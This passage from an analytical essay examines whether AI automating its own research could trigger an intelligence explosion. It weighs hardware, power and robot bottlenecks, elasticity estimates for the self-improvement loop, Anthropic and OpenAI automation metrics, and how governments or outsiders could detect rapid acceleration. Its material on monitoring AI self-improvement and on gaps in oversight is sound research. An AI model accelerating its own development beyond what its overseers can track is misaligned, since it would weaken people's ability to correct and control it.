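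But if the chips take two years to arrive, the first company's effective compute doubles only twice in those two years, compared with a recent rate of more than three doublings a year. If AI had cut the delay to three months, and the company could repeat the fourfold increase each time, its effective compute would double eight times a year. Reaching ten times the recent pace would require a fourfold increase about every three weeks.

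A company can avoid some of the delay by acquiring chips that already exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that a single AI company owns 10 to 40 percent of the world's data-centre AI chips at any time. Buying or renting all the others would multiply its computing power by 2.5 to 10, but the company could do this only once.

### Chips, power and robots are slow to build

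Building a chip factory typically takes three to five years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an early sceptical analysis, argued that delays grow with the size of the order. Nvidia could get about 100,000 more wafers (silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips) in months to years by reserving capacity at TSMC. Ten million more would require new factories, and a billion more would also require more engineers, power plants and toolmakers. On this view, multiplying the whole industry's size could take more than a decade.

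An AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join them, and the memory and packaging can be in shorter supply than the processor. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's supply of this memory and packaging, but only about 12 percent of the most advanced processor production. Processor supply for AI could grow about eightfold by taking all of that production from phones and other products, but further growth would need new capacity. Packaging and memory capacity would have to expand almost immediately, and *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on the hardware demands of AI video, notes that this requires new plants with lead times of several years.

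These shortages mostly slow growth rather than stop it. In early 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that packaging capacity had quadrupled in under two years and was still a bottleneck. Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* cites a projection that TSMC's packaging capacity would rise from about 75,000 wafers a month in 2025 to at least 120,000 by the end of 2026, which is fast for manufacturing but less than a doubling.

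In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt look further ahead and find that a shortage of skilled people will probably keep chipmaking from allowing more than 10³⁶ FLOP of cumulative computation by 2034. That limit is 100 million times the computation that Davidson and Houlden assume for training the first fully automated researcher. AI and robots would also relieve the shortage if they could do the work.

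Electricity generation is also slow to expand. In Binder's model, if AI able to do all human cognitive work arrived today, total generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. Because AI uses a small share of the total, it could grow for some time by taking power from other uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that energy and chip production are unlikely to stop the largest training runs from growing at current rates before 2030, if investment continues. Present limits therefore seem to allow growth at the current pace, but not a sudden jump to ten times that pace.

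For machines to build the factories, the world would first need enough robots to do the work. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The existing supply of reducers, the gearboxes that let small motors move heavy limbs, would be enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. New robot factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West.

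Denain and Rivière think that if demand became almost unlimited at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making 10 million a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build the factories and up to 120,000 to run them. Finding the workers would be easier than getting the factories and gear reducers ready in time.

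Binder expects robot production to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. This is closer to Denain and Rivière's forecast than it looks, because Binder counts robots of every shape. Denain and Rivière also assume that people manage the expansion, and they leave out robots that help build other robots. Their figures are therefore a good guide only to the first two or three years. In both forecasts, total output takes years to double the first time, even if later doublings are much quicker.

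### Speed and warning time

How much warning people would get depends on how far software progresses first. In the gradual scenario, one of three that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software and chip technology can't sustain acceleration, and all three loops together start at about the pace of 2020 to 2024. Progress later speeds up to doubling times of months or less, but only after an industrial expansion that would be hard to miss. Governments could watch chip factories, power plants and robot orders grow for years beforehand.

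In the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly and then stalls while hardware catches up. The first burst could happen inside one company and might come with little warning, but there might then be several years to respond before the next. AI systems far more capable than today's would already be in use when those years began.

People would have the least warning in the rapid scenario, in which software improves by 6 or more orders of magnitude within months and the resulting AI systems find much faster ways to build chips and factories. Present construction times would then be a poor guide, because they reflect what human engineers can do. But better engineering could shorten a factory's design more easily than the time it takes for concrete to set or machines to arrive, so I expect the first new plants would still take a long time to build.

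A hardware-driven explosion would also involve more countries. Most AI chips are in the United States, so a software explosion would probably happen there, perhaps within a single company. Better chips would require cooperation from firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, any of which could notice the acceleration or refuse to cooperate. Mass production of chips and robots would favour countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states. In an economy that doubles every year, a country that started two years before its rivals would have four times their output, so governments that saw the expansion coming might hurry to join it.

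## Is the loop already strong enough to sustain itself?

Parts of the software loop are already running inside a few companies, where it is easier to hide than a boom in chip factories would be. By Cunningham and colleagues' definition, the loop is self-sustaining only if AI would keep accelerating progress without more researchers or chips. Nobody has been able to observe this, because companies have added both every year. Faster progress could come from AI doing research, from the extra chips or from both, so the loop's strength has to be inferred from its parts.

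### Multiplying the links

Better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves the software. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. The acceleration sustains itself if

Returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on capability > 1

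This extends the earlier condition that r must exceed 1. Under full automation, doubling software efficiency doubles research effort, so the last two terms multiply to 1 and only r matters. While people still do much of the work, the same doubling raises research effort by less. If it raised effort by 50 percent, r would have to exceed about 1.7.

Research effort here includes people, experiments and the chips that run AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues set the first term at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. It rises by about 4.5 points when training compute doubles (6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute), and they assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect.

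There is almost no evidence about the middle term, so they calculate how large it would need to be:

1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Each extra point would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

They then make a rough estimate of the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic staff said in a survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this gives

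ln(4) ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percent a point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by a little under 50 percent, about half the increase needed. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening. Chan and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but they cite this calculation, so theirs is not a second estimate.

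### How far below the threshold?

The fourfold gain is probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would lower the estimate to about 4 percent a point. AI also helps only with the labour part of research. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making people four times as productive raises the total by only about 60 percent, or 3 percent a point.

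But an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. Suppose AI doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average gain would still be 9 percent a point, but the recent gain would be about 19 percent a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to rise as AI improves, and point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

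The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate, which includes improvements at every stage of development, puts the growth of software efficiency at tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled each year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, so a gain of 9 percent would be enough. If research effort is growing faster than that, r is lower and the threshold is higher. Faster growth is quite possible, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

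The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends on which reasonable inputs one chooses. About half of the simulations in Tadepalli's later calibration produced an explosion, but that model projects where recent trends would eventually lead and doesn't test whether AI can already sustain the acceleration.

More direct evidence comes from an experiment by Cunningham and other researchers at METR on speeding up the training of NanoGPT. They estimated from interviews with human contributors that each 1 percent improvement cost about $2,500 in labour. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but almost stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars on a run. If most AI research is like this, running more copies of the same agents will soon add very little. But the AI result comes from a single run on one small problem, and better agents might keep finding improvements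 for longer.

AI judgement seems to be improving. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in a research project. Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

The overall pace of progress doesn't yet clearly show a self-sustaining loop. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the loop had been accelerating strongly throughout that period, scores should have risen faster and faster, but a loop that became strong in mid-2026 would hardly have affected a two-year trend.

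### What the companies report

The most detailed company measure is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which rates work from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic reported that 26 percent of its work was at level 4 in August 2026. That share was below 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. By August, more than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

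Epoch AI developed the scale, but Anthropic used its own models to apply it to Slack messages and other internal records. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key metrics.

Anthropic does not claim a correspondingly large increase in speed. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, finds no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI.

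The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, OpenAI may be using AI more without the AI getting much better at research.

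In an outside review, METR (2026) found inadequate support for the conclusion about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Similar doubts apply to the fourfold gain that staff reported later. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before full automation.

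### Why so much automation can bring so little speed

Anthropic's figures can all be correct, because the share of work that AI does is different from the time it saves. Suppose the shares refer to the hours that each kind of work used to take. Suppose also that supervising AI takes a quarter as long as doing the work oneself, and that collaborating with it saves 30 percent of the time. (Both savings are made up.)

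| Kind of work | Hours before AI | Hours now |
|---|---|---|
| People do most of it | 10 | 10 |
| AI collaborates | 64 | 45 |
| AI leads | 26 | 6.5 |
| Total | 100 | 61 |

Researchers would then work about 1.6 times as fast as they did without AI. Even if the work that AI leads took them no time, the figure would rise only to 1.8. If AI had led 1 percent of the work in February and collaborated on another 89 percent, the increase in the share it led to 26 percent would have made researchers only about 18 percent faster.

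Research also needs chips for experiments. If the elasticity of substitution is 1 and labour and compute have equal weights, making researchers 1.6 times as fast raises research effort by less than 30 percent. Work can pile up at the next step too, as it did at Anthropic when AI began to write more code than people could easily review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* calls this an example of Amdahl's law, the formal name for the bottleneck effect that Thorstad emphasised.

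Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues for a larger gain. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. If the new code was as good and as concise as the old, all of Kwa's economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree, and AI might well write longer code, or code that people would not have thought worth writing before. Even if Kwa is right, the result may not conflict with the Opus 5.5 system card, because with the same equal weights, doubling researchers' output would make total research effort only 1.4 times as large.

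AI can do all the engineering in a research project and still not produce research that experts accept. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and other outside researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. A measure that counted the engineering as automated work would have missed these failures, though two cases can't show how often AI research fails.

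### Lasting acceleration or a growth spurt?

The loop could pass the threshold and then fall below it again. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which AI rapidly improves only some of the algorithms used to build a model. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would cut the total cost by 45 percent, but even eliminating its cost entirely would cut the original total by only half. Progress would be fast for a while, then depend on the process that AI could not improve.

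AI could also improve at an accelerating rate in algorithms research while improving more slowly at work that is harder to test. This acceleration might have little effect on the economy outside AI companies, so it might not show up in economic statistics. A benchmark limited to programming, however, could make it look broader than it was.

Ord warns that returns measured over a short period also can't show whether growth will explode. For example, the speed of growth could be A^1.1, which leads to infinity at a finite date, or A × log A, which doesn't. When A is about 22,000, a 1 percent increase in A raises the speed by about 1.1 percent in both cases, so measuring returns at that point wouldn't reveal which formula is right.

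### What would detect an explosion?

Benchmarks can show what AI can do, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that outsiders depend almost entirely on incomplete information that companies choose to release, and that an explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. The most useful missing data would measure each link in the loop and the time the loop takes.

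| Measurement | What it would help to show | Data available now |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency | Returns to research | Widely differing estimates, with little reliable data on models since 2024 |
| Split of spending between people, experiments and AI labour | How fast total research effort is growing | Rough figures for people and experiments, none for AI labour |
| Extra research from a more capable model | The middle link in the loop | Mostly surveys |
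| Generation time | Whether rounds can keep getting shorter | Partial data on training runs |

The split of spending matters because Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort as the average growth of its inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. Suppose staff and experiments triple in a year while AI labour grows 100-fold. Research effort slightly more than triples if AI labour accounts for 1 percent of spending, and grows more than fourfold if it accounts for 10 percent. In the 10 percent case, with software efficiency still tripling, r would be about 0.76 instead of 1, and each point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 20 percent instead of 15.

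According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), companies could collect much of this information fairly easily, including the number of researchers, the distribution of computing power and the share of spending that goes to capital. Recording how researchers spend their time would take more work, but it would show whether AI had freed them for other research or left them reviewing its output. The paper suggests that governments could collect commercially sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals.

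A company could measure the middle link directly by randomly giving some research teams its newest model and others an older one, then comparing their progress. If the models were only one point apart on Epoch's index, the company would have to detect a difference of about 15 percent, which could be hard with a few teams. If they were five points apart, the threshold would correspond to slightly more than twice as much research, which would be much easier to detect. As a cheaper substitute for experiments on labour and chips, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

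How often companies report also matters. In Chan and colleagues' example with an r of about 1.4, progress is only about 20 percent faster after three months but nearly three times as fast after a year. Existing estimates of efficiency growth differ by much more than 20 percent, so comparing different companies' quarterly figures could easily miss the speedup. A company that used the same method every quarter would have a better chance of noticing it, even if its estimates of the absolute rate were wrong.

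Anthropic and OpenAI publish some measures of productivity and AI use. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither has proposed a level of those measures at which it would limit automation.
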